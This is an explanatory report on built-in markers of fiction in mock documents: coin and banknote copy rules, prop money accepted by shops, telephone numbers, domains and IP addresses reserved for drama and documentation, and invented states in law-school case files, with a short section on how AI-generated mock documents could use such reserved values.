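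The timing of the mark matters too. In 2019, an anti-counterfeiting foundation asked the FTC whether collectors could stamp "COPY" on unmarked imitation coins, perhaps as a service at coin shows. In an FTC staff opinion, *Anti-Counterfeiting Educational Foundation, Inc*, Millard (2019) replied that they could, but that this would not excuse whoever had made or imported the coin without the mark. American makers must apply the word during manufacture, and importers must ensure that it is there before the coin enters the country. A seller therefore cannot put the required word on the packaging instead, as Sek did.

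The FTC has also considered whether an impossible date can replace the word "COPY". "Fantasy coins" are real coins that private companies have altered to show dates when they could not have been minted, such as a Roosevelt dime dated 1945, a year before the design appeared. When the FTC reviewed its rules, some people wanted it to let such coins go unmarked, while others wanted a "FANTASY" stamp or a ban. In the Federal Register (2016), the FTC declined to write a special rule, but pointed to its 1978 decision that coins resembling government issues with slightly different dates still needed the word "COPY", because people could mistake them for originals. Only someone who knows the history of the design can tell that a 1945 Roosevelt dime is impossible. The 31st of February is a better marker because readers need no special knowledge to see that it is wrong.

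There is little direct evidence that the coin rule prevents fraud. The FTC's 2014 review drew six comments. Those that addressed the rule's value supported it, and one dealer called the Act "a brilliant effort", but the FTC's account of the review gives no figures for fraud before and after the rule. Counterfeiters who intend to deceive collectors have no reason to stamp their coins, and the foundation's question in 2019 suggests that unmarked imitations were still in circulation.

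### What makes a mark hard to remove

Sek's customers could remove the disclaimer without touching the card. Removing "COPY" from a coin means filling the letters or grinding down the surrounding metal, which is likely to leave damage. Coin collectors examine surfaces closely and pay according to condition, so they have a good chance of noticing. A barman who looks at a licence for a few seconds may well miss a scratched patch. The same mark can therefore be much less effective on an identity card than on a coin.

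The coin rule is weaker for materials that cannot be stamped, where printing the word is enough. Film banknotes are also usually marked with printed words.

The digital licence templates that websites sold in 1999 came in layers, so a user could hide the state seal with a click, insert a new photograph and put the seal back on top. A user could remove a disclaimer just as quickly if it were on its own layer. Merging the words into the image makes them harder to remove, but the AI tools used to alter receipts could probably remove them too.

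In an AI-made mock licence, the card's content is therefore the closest equivalent to a sunken "COPY". A bar could train its staff to work out customers' ages using licences from an obviously invented state with a silly seal and motto. A forger would have to replace the state's name, seal, motto and address format, which would be about as much work as starting from scratch. An invented state would not work for a lesson on the security features of a real Maine licence, since trainees need to see the real design.

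## Film banknotes that shops accept as money

Prop banknotes stand in for cash in films, plays and music videos, and they usually have words such as "MovieMoney" or "Prop copy" on them. Shops still accept these notes as money, often with the words intact. American novelty identity cards could not provide this evidence, because hardly any sellers put an indelible disclaimer on the card.

### Marked notes in Germany

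The best series of figures comes from the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, which counts the counterfeit euro notes found in German payments. Many are what it calls simple counterfeits, which have "MovieMoney" on the front or "Prop copy" on the back and don't imitate the watermark, hologram or other security features. People can buy them online as film and theatre props, according to the Bundesbank's release about 2020, *More counterfeit €10 and €20 banknotes in circulation*.

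Most of the 41,950 counterfeits the Bundesbank reported for 2021 were marked notes (*Fewer counterfeits in circulation*). Marked notes were also the largest share of the 44,145 counterfeits in 2022 (*More counterfeits in circulation*) and a large proportion of the 56,572 in 2023 (*Considerably more counterfeits in circulation*). The total number of counterfeits rose to 72,413 in 2024, then fell to 67,963 in 2025. There were 30,007 in the first half of 2026, when the share of simple counterfeits rose slightly.

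Simple counterfeit notes used to be mainly tens and twenties, but a growing number in 2025 were fifties, according to the Bundesbank's *Loss arising from counterfeits falls significantly*. In its 2026 release *Fewer counterfeits in circulation*, the Bundesbank also reported more notes marked "facsimile" or "Geçersiz". "Geçersiz" is Turkish for "invalid", so a German cashier who noticed it might not understand the warning.

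On some notes, someone had covered "MovieMoney" with an imitation signature, according to the Bundesbank's *More counterfeit €200 and €500 banknotes in circulation*, on the first half of 2023, and *Volume of counterfeits in Germany up again*, on 2024. This hides a warning and adds a detail people expect, because genuine euro notes bear the signature of the European Central Bank's president. The German broadcaster DW describes the words as "often obscured" in this way, but the Bundesbank says only that it happened on some notes. Many of the others evidently passed with the words visible.

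### What the counts leave out

The Bundesbank counts only notes that someone has used as payment. If a cashier reads "Prop copy" and hands the note back, it does not enter the figures. The data therefore show that people often accept notes despite the words, but calculating how often the words prevent this would require knowing how many marked notes people had tried to spend. Banks can also easily recognise marked notes later, so the counts may include a larger share of them than of skilful forgeries, which can remain in circulation.

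R&W Online (2021) reported that Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office counted 140,400 counterfeit notes in 2020, compared with the Bundesbank's 58,751. The police figure is higher, probably because it includes notes that officers seized before anyone spent them.

Most Bundesbank releases do not give an exact share for marked notes, but Landeskriminalamt Sachsen-Anhalt (2026), the state criminal police office of Saxony-Anhalt, reported that altered banknote designs made up 27 per cent of the fakes taken out of circulation in 2025. It did not specify whether this figure was for the state or the whole country. A national figure would mean about 18,350 notes, fewer than the roughly 21,000 needed for a bare majority in 2021. In that case, other kinds of counterfeit would account for the growth in the total between those years.

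The supply of marked notes far exceeds the number that reach German tills. Romanian authorities intercepted more than 4.8 million euro notes with altered designs during a European operation in 2025, according to a Europol statement reported by The Portugal News (2026).

### Why people miss the words

The Bundesbank's analysis centre classes notes marked "Movie Money" or "Prop Copy" as capable of deceiving people in payments, according to Landeskriminalamt Sachsen-Anhalt. The Bundesbank also describes simple counterfeits as very easy to identify. Both descriptions can be right, because people can still accept an obvious fake if they don't inspect it.

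*Movie Money* (2026), a press release from Munich's local court, the Amtsgericht München, describes the criminal case of a 25-year-old man who spent fake €100 notes at two petrol stations in January 2024 and tried to spend another at a supermarket the next day. He admitted that he had meant to deceive the cashiers, but argued that the notes were clearly recognisable as play money.

The court examined the notes and found that they were very good colour copies with no security features. The words "Prop Copy" were on the back, at the side, in small but legible letters similar in colour to the rest of the design. A person holding a note in the usual way would cover them with a finger. One cashier recognised a fake by its missing security features but did not see the words even on closer inspection. The court convicted the man and gave him a suspended sentence of one year.

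Other European courts have been less willing to convict. RAND's *Movie Money in the EU* (2024) reports that judges have been hard to convince that such an obvious fake counts as counterfeiting. It concludes that the disclaimers are easy to miss and serve mainly to cover criminal intentions. The disclaimers may therefore help defendants more than cashiers. The study behind the article is confidential, so outsiders cannot check how many cases it covers.

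Changes to the design can fail in the same way as disclaimers, because they are of little use if nobody reads them. *Dolla Dolla Bills Y'all*, Roos's article about prop makers, reports that American prop notes may have the motto "In Dog We Trust" or the name "President Frankin", a garbled reference to Benjamin Franklin, who was never president. These built-in markers are jokes that anyone could understand. But the article also reports that people were still spending prop money across the United States, including two men who bought two used cars in Georgia with more than $3,000 of it.

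People rarely look closely at banknotes. *Finding counterfeited banknotes* (van der Horst, Snell and Theeuwes, 2020) cites a Dutch survey in which 70 per cent of respondents had not deliberately checked a note in the previous five years. In an internal study by the Dutch central bank, most cashiers took no more than three seconds to decide whether to accept a note. People receiving a note mainly want to know its value, which is the only feature that prop notes usually reproduce accurately.

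Van der Horst and colleagues also ran two experiments with 40 genuine notes and 20 counterfeits that had each fooled at least one person in real life. In the first, 63 members of the public judged pictures of the notes on a screen. In the second, 30 people handled the actual notes, half of them blindfolded.

The researchers measured performance with a statistic called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

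The hit rate is the share of fakes that a person calls fake, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine notes called fake. The function z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and the researchers treated 1.25 as reasonably good. The last column below converts the scores into the accuracy of someone who does equally well on genuine and fake notes.

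| What the public could do | d′ | Equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| See a picture for half a second | 0.86 | 67% |
| Touch the note for about a second, blindfolded | 0.58 | 61% |
| See and touch the note for about a second | 1.8 | 82% |
| See and touch the note for up to ten seconds | 2.4 | 88% |

Handling the note for longer improved the results, but looking at the picture for longer did not reliably do so. In a similar test by sight alone, reported in Raymond and Jones's *Strategic Eye Movements are Used to Support Object Authentication* (2019), 26 British adults accepted about a third of the counterfeit £5 notes they saw.

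Shop staff probably do worse than these volunteers, who knew that they were judging whether notes were acceptable and saw far more fakes than a cashier would. A third of the notes in the Dutch experiments were fake, whereas the counterfeits withdrawn in Europe in 2018 equalled 0.003 per cent of the genuine notes in circulation. Van der Horst and colleagues cite research on visual searches in which people missed targets more than four times as often when the targets appeared in 1 per cent of trials as when they appeared in 50 per cent.

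### Rules that change the format

In 2020, the European Central Bank (2020) tightened its rules because more copies were turning up that the public might mistake for real notes. Some had small notices saying that they were copies or only for use in films. The current rules (European Central Bank, 2013, as amended) apply to a copy even if someone has altered its letters or symbols or added new ones. The maker of a full-size, two-sided paper note therefore has to change its format to make it lawful, and printing "MovieMoney" on it is not enough.

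American law also relies on format. It allowed only black-and-white illustrations of U.S. currency until the U.S. Secret Service (1996), which investigates counterfeiting, issued a rule permitting colour. The Bureau of Engraving and Printing's *Currency Image Use* sets out the current conditions for colour copies, and the table compares these conditions with the euro rules.

| | United States, colour copies | Euro area |
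|---|---|---|
| One-sided copy | Less than 75% or more than 150% of the original's length and width | At most 75% or at least 125% |
| Two-sided copy | Not permitted | At most 50% or at least 200% |
| Digital files | The maker must delete them after final use | Online images need low resolution and the word "SPECIMEN" |

The euro rules also allow copies made of a material that looks and feels clearly different from banknote paper, and one-sided copies of less than a third of a note. A film-maker who needs something else can apply for an exemption, but must satisfy the central bank that the public could not mistake the copy for a real note.

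A genuine €50 note is 140 millimetres long and 77 high. According to the European Central Bank's *FAQ on reproduction rules for euro banknotes*, a two-sided paper copy must be either at least 280 by 154 millimetres or at most 70 by 38.5. The larger copy would not fit in a wallet without folding, and the other is smaller than a bank card.

People can notice a difference like that without reading anything. They usually hold a note with the thumb on the front and a finger on the back, so they feel both sides even when they see only one. They also put it away with other notes, which makes an odd size more obvious. Several studies cited by van der Horst and colleagues found that people checked a note when it "felt different". People notice a printed word only if they look at the right part of the note and understand the language.

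This is a reasonable argument for changing the size, but the experiments did not test it. Touch alone gave the worst results in the Dutch study, and shops accept prop notes even though their paper often feels wrong. Small differences in size are probably useless as markers, since the two valid versions of the €100 note differ in height by 5 millimetres. The legal margins are much wider than that.

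A copy of a banknote can differ greatly in size from the original and still be about the size of another genuine note. At 75 per cent of the original's length and width, a copy of a €500 note measures 120 by 61.5 millimetres, almost exactly the size of a €5 note. The euro rules permit a paper copy of that size only if one side is blank, so the back would still show that it is a copy.

Size does not work as a marker for a digital image, because anyone can print the file at a different size. The European Central Bank instead limits online images to 72 dots per inch at full size, which is about 397 by 218 pixels for a €50 note. The word "SPECIMEN" must also run diagonally across the image in an opaque, contrasting colour. It must be at least three-quarters as long as the note, with letters at least 15 per cent of the note's height. On a full-size €50 image, the word would be at least 105 millimetres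 long, with letters more than 11 millimetres high. A finger could not cover a word that size, although it could cover the "Prop Copy" on the Munich notes. An AI-made picture of a euro note on a public website would have to meet the same conditions.

### What the rules cost film-makers

The makers of the 2001 action comedy *Rush Hour 2* ordered prop notes with a face value of $1 billion to blow up in Las Vegas. Some people got hold of the notes and spent them. The Associated Press' *Some finders cashing in their fake movie money* (2001) reported that by June 2001 the Secret Service was asking film-makers to return the money.

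The notes were the same size as real ones, and the Secret Service considered them "just too close to genuine". Its agents had found 19 that people had passed as real in the Las Vegas and Los Angeles areas, according to Deseret News' *Agents target use of bogus movie cash*. They seized more than $180 million of the prop money in Las Vegas and another $22 million from the manufacturer, Independent Studio Services. They also ordered the company to stop making the notes and wrote to every production company that had bought them.

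According to Roos, the notes were all hundreds, so the 19 that passed had a total face value of $1,900. The seizures came to about two million notes. Gregg Bilson Jr., who ran the company, told Roos that the paper for the whole order had cost $77,000, before printing and labour. Bilson, who had an interest in shifting the blame, said that a Secret Service agent had warned the producers during filming that the notes were too realistic, but that nobody had told him.

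Now I Know's *Top Billing* puts the company's loss from the seizures at $160,000, based on a cost of 8 cents a note. This rough estimate may be too high, since the company had presumably already sold the notes that agents seized in Las Vegas. The seizures also led Independent Studio Services to stop printing prop money permanently. It now sells stacks of blank paper for productions to top with a real note, and Bilson encourages film-makers to use real money where they can, which is legal.

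Printing the notes at a legal size would have avoided the seizure but might have spoiled the scene. Pam Elyea, co-owner of another prop house, told Deseret News that odd-sized notes look like "play money" on screen. The audience can judge a note's size against the actor's hand, so a note 50% longer than a real one is hard to disguise.

Other changes are easier to hide from an audience, which sees only what the camera shows. RJ Rappaport, who runs a prop company in Atlanta, sells two main kinds of note, according to Roos. Notes for background shots are printed on both sides, with enough changes that Rappaport says they are impossible to mistake for real money. Notes for close-ups look very realistic on one side and are blank on the other. Rappaport says no one has ever used his notes in a crime, but he has a commercial reason to say so. A blank back alone does not meet the American conditions,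 which also require the note to be the wrong size.

The same method would suit other paper props. If a film shows a court summons on a desk across the room, the court can have an absurd name and the text can be nonsense, because the audience won't be able to read it. If the camera moves close enough to show the heading, the prop maker can still leave the back blank and put nonsense in the paragraphs below the frame. Someone who later picked up the summons would see these signs if they read more of it than people usually read of a banknote.

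## Telephone numbers, names and countries reserved for fiction

Props and mock documents often need a telephone number, and a number that a writer makes up may already belong to someone. Reserved identifiers are ones that an authority promises not to issue, so nobody who dials a reserved telephone number will reach a stranger. Anyone who doubts the document can also look the number up on a published list.

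Reserved identifiers are useful as built-in markers because readers can check them against a published list. If a clerk finds the telephone number of a restaurant called "The Imaginary Spoon" on a regulator's list of numbers for drama, the clerk knows that no real restaurant has that number. The clerk would learn little from searching for the name and finding nothing, since many small restaurants have no website.

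### The ranges and the promises behind them

| Type | Reserved values |
|---|---|
| North American telephone | 555-0100 to 555-0199, after any area code |
| Birmingham (0121), Bristol (0117), Edinburgh (0131), Glasgow (0141), Leeds (0113), Leicester (0116), Liverpool (0151), Manchester (0161), Nottingham (0115), Reading (0118), Sheffield (0114) | 496 0000 to 496 0999, after the area code |
| Cardiff | 029 2018 0000 to 029 2018 0999 |
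| London | 020 7946 0000 to 020 7946 0999 |
| Northern Ireland | 028 9649 6000 to 028 9649 6999 |
| Tyneside, Durham and Sunderland | 0191 498 0000 to 0191 498 0999 |
| British landline in no particular area | 01632 960000 to 960999 |
| British mobile | 07700 900000 to 900999 |
| British freephone | 08081 570000 to 570999 |
| British premium rate | 0909 8790000 to 8790999 |
| UK-wide | 03069 990000 to 990999 |
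| Web and email names | example.com, example.net, example.org, and anything ending in .test, .example, .invalid or .localhost |
| Internet (IPv4) addresses | 192.0.2.0 to 192.0.2.255, 198.51.100.0 to 198.51.100.255, 203.0.113.0 to 203.0.113.255 |

ATIS's *555 NXX Line Number Reference Document* (2017), a history by an American telecommunications industry body, shows that some 555 numbers have been real, although many people think all of them are fictional. Telephone companies originally used 555 mainly for directory enquiries, on 555-1212. In 1994 the industry opened the other numbers to businesses that wanted to sell information by telephone, but reserved 100 for entertainment and advertising. At the end of 2014, 7,831 assignments were in effect, although holders had certified fewer than 100 numbers as being in service. NANPA, which administers North American numbers, recovered nearly all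 of the assigned numbers in 2015 and 2016.

Of the 10,000 possible 555 numbers, 9,898 were then neither assigned nor reserved. Two, 555-1212 and 555-4334, were still working, and NANPA's *555 Line Numbers* still lists both as in use. A script that uses 555-7391 is therefore probably harmless today, but the industry could decide to issue that number again.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, sets aside 1,000 numbers in each range on its list. It says only that it will not allocate these numbers "in the foreseeable future". It has also left many area codes off the list to keep enough numbers for real customers.

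Engineers reserved web names and internet addresses for a slightly different reason. Eastlake and Panitz (1999), in *Reserved Top Level DNS Names*, warned that test programs can end up running on the public internet, and that examples written only for manuals can be copied into working software. If an example contains a real company's address, a program that uses it will contact that company. The ending ".invalid" is reserved for names that people should recognise as invalid at a glance.

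An internet address is a number that identifies a device on a network. The three reserved blocks contain 256 addresses each. *IPv4 Address Blocks Reserved for Documentation* (Arkko, Cotton and Vegoda, 2010) states that these addresses are not to be assigned to any end party, and advises network operators to block traffic to and from them. The 65,536 addresses in another block, 128.66.0.0/16, were available for ordinary use, but people had assumed they were reserved because the block had appeared in examples for years. People had made the same mistake about most 555 telephone numbers.

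### Utopia and Erika Mustermann

Official specimens use invented countries and people. The sample passports in Doc 9303, the International Civil Aviation Organization's standard for travel documents, come from a state called Utopia, with the three-letter code UTO. Many readers will recognise the name of Thomas More's imaginary island, and a program that checks the code against a list of real countries will find no match. Law schools and emergency planners also invent states and countries, though no international standard covers these.

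The specimen holder on German identity cards is Erika Mustermann. *Muster* means "sample", so her surname is roughly "Sampleman". *Personalausweis*, a page from Germany's interior ministry (Bundesministerium des Innern und für Heimat), describes her as a "fictional person". *Digitale Identifizierung mit dem deutschen Online-Ausweis*, a guide for businesses and public bodies from the Bundesministerium des Innern, für Bau und Heimat, shows a card on which she was born Erika Gabler in Berlin on 12 August 1964.

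The name Erika Mustermann is a weaker guarantee of fiction than a drama telephone number. A regulator controls who receives a number, but the interior ministry does not control what parents name their children, so a real person could be called Erika Mustermann. The name is also conspicuous only to people who know some German. A hotel receptionist in Lisbon might copy it into the register without realising that it is a placeholder.

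### The Social Security number in the wallet

In 1938 the E. H. Ferree company, a wallet manufacturer in Lockport, New York, put a sample Social Security card in each wallet to show that a real one would fit. The American government uses Social Security numbers to track workers' earnings and benefits. For the sample, a company executive chose the real number of his secretary, Hilda Schrader Whitcher, which was 078-05-1120.

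The sample card was half the normal size, entirely red, and had the word "specimen" across its face, according to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Cards Issued by Woolworth*. Woolworth and other department stores sold the wallets all over the country, and many buyers still used the number as their own. Use peaked in 1943, at 5,755 people. The agency cancelled the number, gave Whitcher a new one and told the public not to use the old one. But more than 40,000 people reported it as theirs over the years, and 12 were still using it in 1977.

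The card's size, its colour and the word "specimen" failed to stop people using the number because they did not need to present the card. They only had to copy the nine digits onto a form, where the number looked like any other. Most were probably not committing fraud. "They thought it was their own," Whitcher said later. She found the episode mostly a nuisance, and the FBI came to her door to ask about it.

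A made-up number caused much less trouble. In 1940 the Social Security Board, which then ran the programme, illustrated a pamphlet with a card numbered 219-09-9999. In 1962 a woman in Provo, Utah, complained that her new employer would not accept that number, and showed the pamphlet to prove it was hers. She had been misled, but the number did not belong to anyone else. The Social Security Administration knows of more than a dozen similar cases, usually involving made-up numbers.

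These cases suggest that using a reserved number limits the damage from misuse but does not prevent it. They also show why a mock document needs safe values in its individual fields as well as a marker across the page. If someone copies the bank details from a mock invoice into a payment system, the word "SPECIMEN" is not copied with them.

### The telephone number in Squid Game

The South Korean drama *Squid Game*, which Netflix released on 17 September 2021, is about people in debt who play children's games to the death for money. They receive a business card with a telephone number on it. The number belonged to a real person, who had used it for more than ten years, according to Hwang, in *"I'll Join Squid Game..." Thousands of Calls Flood In*. Callers rang day and night, some to ask to join the game and others to swear and hang up. The owner told a newspaper that there had been more than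 4,000 calls and texts, according to Snopes' *Is Netflix Removing Phone Numbers That Appear in 'Squid Game'?*

The makers of *Squid Game* had tried to prevent calls to a real phone number by showing only the last eight digits. They did not know that the telephone network would add the missing prefix automatically, according to Reuters' *Netflix to edit 'Squid Game' phone number after woman inundated with calls*. An incomplete number is therefore not always a safe built-in marker of fiction.

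The owner could not easily switch numbers because clients had the old one. Reuters reports that the owner turned down 1 million won ($840) in compensation and that a later offer went up to 5 million won. Netflix and the production company said they would edit the scenes where necessary (Lee, 2021, *Netflix to edit scenes with real phone number in 'Squid Game'*). Someone whose number differed by one digit also received constant calls from people who had misread the card.

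Reserving numbers in blocks also helps when someone misreads one. British drama numbers are reserved in blocks of 1,000, so a viewer who gets one of the last three digits wrong still dials a reserved number and reaches nobody.

The Korean Film Council, a South Korean public body, offers safe numbers to film-makers, but Reuters reports that series made for streaming services did not have access to them. Ofcom posted on Instagram that the use of a real number "wouldn't happen in the UK because of Ofcom rules", The Independent reported. That claim is too strong, because Ofcom's own page only recommends its drama numbers, and a British producer who overlooked the list could still use a real one.

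### Why invented personal names are weaker

No authority reserves personal names for fiction. An invented name might belong to a real person now or in the future. A database search can find some people with a given name but cannot prove that there are no others.

Film companies deal with this by clearing names before they shoot. A researcher usually lists the script's characters, businesses, addresses and telephone numbers, then looks for real matches in directories and professional registers. The search covers a character's job and location as well as the name. If a script has a corrupt Leeds surgeon called Graham Pell, and Leeds has exactly one surgeon of that name, the company will normally rename the character. It can usually keep the name if there are no matches, or if so many people match that none could plausibly claim to be the target. Insurers who cover productions against libel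 claims commonly ask for this work.

Clearance protects real people, but it does not mark a document as fiction. The name "David Smith" can be easy to clear because it is so common.

Many films and novels also have a notice saying that the characters are fictitious and any resemblance to real people is coincidental. On a mock document, this would be a detachable disclaimer. It also offers limited legal protection, as the English case *E. Hulton & Co v Jones* (1910) illustrates. A newspaper published a humorous article about Artemus Jones, a churchwarden from Peckham enjoying himself in Dieppe with a woman who was not his wife. The paper said it had made him up. A barrister named Thomas Artemus Jones sued for libel, and people who knew him testified that they thought the article was about him. The jury awarded him £1,750.

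The House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld the award. It held that a publisher's intention did not matter if reasonable readers would take the words to refer to the claimant. The article had no notice saying its characters were fictitious, but the paper made essentially that claim in its defence. A notice can still help, because a court may consider it when deciding what readers would have understood. English law now also gives publishers a possible defence for innocent mistakes if they offer a correction, an apology and compensation.

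The same risk applies to an AI-made news article about an invented embezzler with an ordinary name and a real home town. If the article circulates without its notice, someone in that town with the same name could be harmed. Using an invented town would greatly reduce the risk because no real person lives there.

### What these markers cost writers

A novelist can often avoid the problem by leaving out the digits when a character dials a number, and a film director can keep the number out of shot. The choice of marker matters when the audience has to see or hear the number.

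American viewers are likely to recognise 555 as fictional. Kotaku, a video game site, calls it a "phony phone prefix", and the fan wiki TV Tropes introduces the subject with a joke advertisement for "555-FAKE-NUMBER". Both show that the convention is familiar, but neither measures how much recognising the prefix spoils a scene. It probably matters little in a comedy and more in a thriller where the number is a clue.

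British drama numbers avoid this problem because they have ordinary area codes. They look like real numbers, as Deutsche Telekom's *Phone Numbers* points out, so an audience is unlikely to notice one. The table gives a rough judgement of how some common choices compare.

| What the audience sees | Would it break belief? | Would it fail a check? |
|---|---|---|
| 555-0123 | Probably, for North Americans | Yes, against NANPA's list |
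| 020 7946 0123 | Rarely | Yes, against Ofcom's list |
| anna@example.com | Probably | Yes, the domain is reserved |
| 203.0.113.7 on a hacker's screen | Only for network specialists | Yes, the address is reserved |
| A passport from Utopia | Yes, unless the story is a fantasy or satire | Yes, no such country exists |
| A plausible invented surname | No | Not reliably |

The London number is the best of these for a screenwriter because it is a forensic marker, so it protects the public without disturbing the audience. However, a reader who relies on the document without checking the number won't notice the marker either. The name "The Imaginary Spoon" would warn a clerk, but it would ruin a serious restaurant scene.

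Reserved lists also limit where a British story can be set. Ofcom reserves no numbers under York's area code, 01904, so a television writer who wants a York landline must use either an unreserved number with that code or a reserved one with 01632, which local viewers will know is wrong. For an email address, the production company could register a believable domain, but it would have to keep paying for it. If the registration lapsed, a stranger could buy the domain and receive whatever fans sent there.

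### What an AI system could do with the lists

Companies already give human writers rules of this kind. *IP addresses*, part of the software company Splunk's style guide, lists the reserved blocks that writers should use for fictitious internet addresses. An AI system could have a similar table for every field that has a reserved range. If asked for a receipt from a London café, it would use a telephone number between 020 7946 0000 and 020 7946 0999 and a web address ending in ".example".

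The system should look these values up in a table instead of relying on its training. Films and websites contain many 555 numbers outside the hundred reserved for fiction, so a model that imitates them could easily choose one. The table also needs regular updates, because authorities can change their ranges.

Expense software could also recognise reserved values easily. It would only have to compare the telephone number on a receipt with the published ranges, whereas the detectors tested on AI-made receipts had to judge whether the image looked artificial. A genuine business should never have one of these numbers, so nearly all false alarms would come from misprints or scanning errors. A fraudster who knew about the check could defeat it by changing the number.

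Many fields on a receipt or letter have no range reserved for fiction. The system has to invent the names of people, businesses, streets and most towns, and it cannot be sure that a plausible name is unused. An obviously invented name such as Exampleton avoids this problem but does not suit every document. If a novelist needs a believable name, the system can check for a real match in the same town and profession, as a clearance researcher would, but it should not claim that the name is safe.

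Some numbers can be made invalid by arithmetic, so no authority has to promise not to issue them. The last digit of a payment card number is a check digit. To test the number, software starts at the right and doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The total must be a multiple of 10. For 4111 1111 1111 1111 the total is 30, so the number passes. If the last digit is 2, the total is 31 and the number fails. An AI system can therefore make up the first 15 digits and choose a wrong last digit, and no card that follows the standard will have that number. Most people would not notice the wrong digit, so it is a forensic marker. Anyone who knows the rule can correct it.

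Users may also supply real values, as the wallet company did with Whitcher's number. Someone who uploads a genuine invoice and asks for "one like this" for a lesson may not think about the supplier's telephone number or bank details. The safest default is to replace all such details and tell the user, who can ask for one back if the lesson depends on it.

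## Law-school case files set in invented states

For decades, American law teachers have had their students practise on transcripts, police reports and court papers that look much like real ones but are set in invented states.

### Nita, Franklin and Midlands

The National Institute for Trial Advocacy (NITA), which trains trial lawyers, sets many of its case files in the state of Nita. A case file is a bundle of papers that students use to prepare and conduct a trial. In *State of Nita v. Danny Dawson*, Dawson faces charges of murder and driving under the influence after a fatal car crash. The prosecution has four witnesses, the defence has four, and either side can call another three. The exhibits include a voicemail that a woman left just before the crash.

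NITA's files usually give years relative to the trial. YR-0 is the year the class tries the case, YR-1 the year before, and YR-2 the year before that. Students replace these codes with actual years when they speak in the mock courtroom. The system lets teachers reuse a file for years without changing anyone's age or the time between events. It is also a good built-in marker of fiction, because no real accident report has the date "14 June YR-1", and the code will never look normal, as a future date does once it has passed. The main drawback is that a relative date has no fixed day of the week, which matters if an alibi depends on what a witness does on Tuesdays.

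The invented state of Franklin appears in the Multistate Performance Test (MPT), which many American states use in the exam that qualifies people to practise law. Candidates have 90 minutes for each task, such as writing a brief or a letter to a client, and work from a "File" of facts and a "Library" of law. The National Conference of Bar Examiners' *July 2018 MPTs and Point Sheets* (2018) places Franklin in the fictitious Fifteenth Circuit with two other invented states, Columbia and Olympia. The real numbered circuits, which are regions of the federal appeal courts, stop at eleven. The Conference's *Instructions for Taking the MPT* (2023) keeps the same geography. Its *2018 MPT Summaries* (2018) describes another task, for which candidates needed Franklin's constitution, election code and attorney general's opinions.

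College students in American Mock Trial Association (AMTA) competitions argue cases in Midlands, which Colorado College's *Regional Tournament* page describes to volunteer judges as the "fictional 51st state". The 2026–27 case concerns a wildfire that kills 12 people in Rapid Valley, Midlands, according to Bowling Green State University's *Mock-Trial Cases*. AMTA's cases also use real places and ordinary dates. In a 2001 case listed in AMTA's *Past Case Materials*, a lawyer from a Midlands firm died on Mount Everest on 10 May 2000.

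These names stand out to anyone who knows the American states, but less so to other readers. A British reader may take "Midlands" for the region around Birmingham. Franklin is also a common American place name, and settlers in what is now Tennessee declared a State of Franklin in 1784, although Congress never admitted it.

Some organisers use a real state and invent only the county. *2024-2025 Missouri High School Mock Trial Case Packet* (Jones, 2024) sets a prosecution in Southfield County, Missouri. Readers may not notice that the county is invented, since few people could list Missouri's 114 counties. The case number, "2024-2025", is a better clue because it is the school year. Organisers may also rely on a disclaimer that can be separated from the case file. The South Texas Mock Trial Challenge's *2024 Local Rules Model Rules of Conduct for Mock Trial* (2024) describe the people, organisations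 and events in the problem as "purely fictional", but this cannot help someone who finds a witness statement without the rules.

### Inside State of Franklin v. Hale

In one of the two MPT tasks in July 2018, a jury had convicted Henry Hale of attempted murder for shooting Bobby Trumbull. Hale wanted a new trial, and candidates had to write the prosecution's argument against it.

The evidence is deliberately messy. A resident, Sarah Reed, told a detective that she had seen Hale arguing with another man, heard a shot and then seen Hale run away. The defence says she later withdrew this account in a statement the prosecution never disclosed. Trumbull identified Hale at the trial, but the defence says he had told an ambulance worker that he was not certain who had shot him. Hale married Reed two months after the shooting and kept her from testifying by using spousal privilege, a rule that can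 prevent one spouse from testifying against the other. The judge let the jury hear her first account anyway, after the prosecution argued that Hale had wrongfully made her unavailable.

The table separates what the examiners invented from what they kept realistic.

| Part of the file | Invented | Realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Franklin and the Fifteenth Circuit | Trial court, appeal court and supreme court |
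| People and places | Hale, Reed, Trumbull and the Starwood Apartments | Ordinary names |
| Dates | The events themselves | Calendar dates in 2017 and 2018, in a workable order |
| Law | Franklin's statutes and precedents, such as *State v. Preston* (2011) | *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) and other U.S. Supreme Court cases |
| Documents | Their contents | The layout of a memo, a brief and a trial transcript |
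| Evidence | The testimony | Hearsay, unclear motives and witnesses who contradict themselves |

A candidate must first apply the three parts of *Brady*: whether the undisclosed evidence favoured the defendant, whether the government suppressed it, and whether it was material. Evidence is material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result. The candidate must also address whether Hale married Reed to stop her testifying. Reed told the court that Hale loved her but had also wanted to marry quickly, before the trial. Finally, the candidate must argue whether any of the errors justifies a new trial.

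The candidate has to find a legal test in the precedents, match it to the testimony and deal with unhelpful facts, which would be much the same work if the case were set in a real state such as Ohio. The defence brief, for example, claims that Reed identified Hale "as the shooter", although its own summary of her interview says only that she heard the shot. A careful candidate can spot the exaggeration without knowing any real state's law.

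Inventing the law may also make the test fairer. State laws differ, so a problem set in Ohio would favour candidates who had studied there. The National Conference of Bar Examiners says that the MPT does not test knowledge of substantive law, and the Library contains all the law that candidates need. The instructions warn them that a familiar case may have been changed.

The exam can use ordinary dates because it is written for a single sitting. The prosecutor's memo is dated 24 July 2018, the day candidates took the test. A teacher who wanted to reuse the file could date the shooting 20 June YR-1, the wedding 25 August YR-1 and the trial 26 April YR-0 without changing the intervals between them. An impossible date would be a worse choice, because if Hale had married Reed on 31 February, a candidate could argue that the marriage never happened and so there was no spousal privilege.

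### Where the markers run out

The file's real authorities make it more believable to an outsider. Someone who looks up *Brady v. Maryland* will find a real case with the correct citation, and may not check *State v. Preston*. A real case that the examiners have modified is riskier still, because a search would confirm its name even if they had changed what the court decided.

*State of Franklin v. Iris Logan* (2024), a newer MPT file from the National Conference of Bar Examiners, shows what can happen when a page is separated from the rest. In the case, a purse snatching leads to a fatal crash at a junction where the traffic lights have failed. The district attorney's address is in "Centralia, Franklin 33705", which uses a real postcode from St Petersburg, Florida. At a hearing, the prosecutor asks two witnesses to confirm that the events happened in the State of Franklin. Real prosecutors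 ask similar questions to show that the court has jurisdiction, so the marker fits naturally into the testimony.

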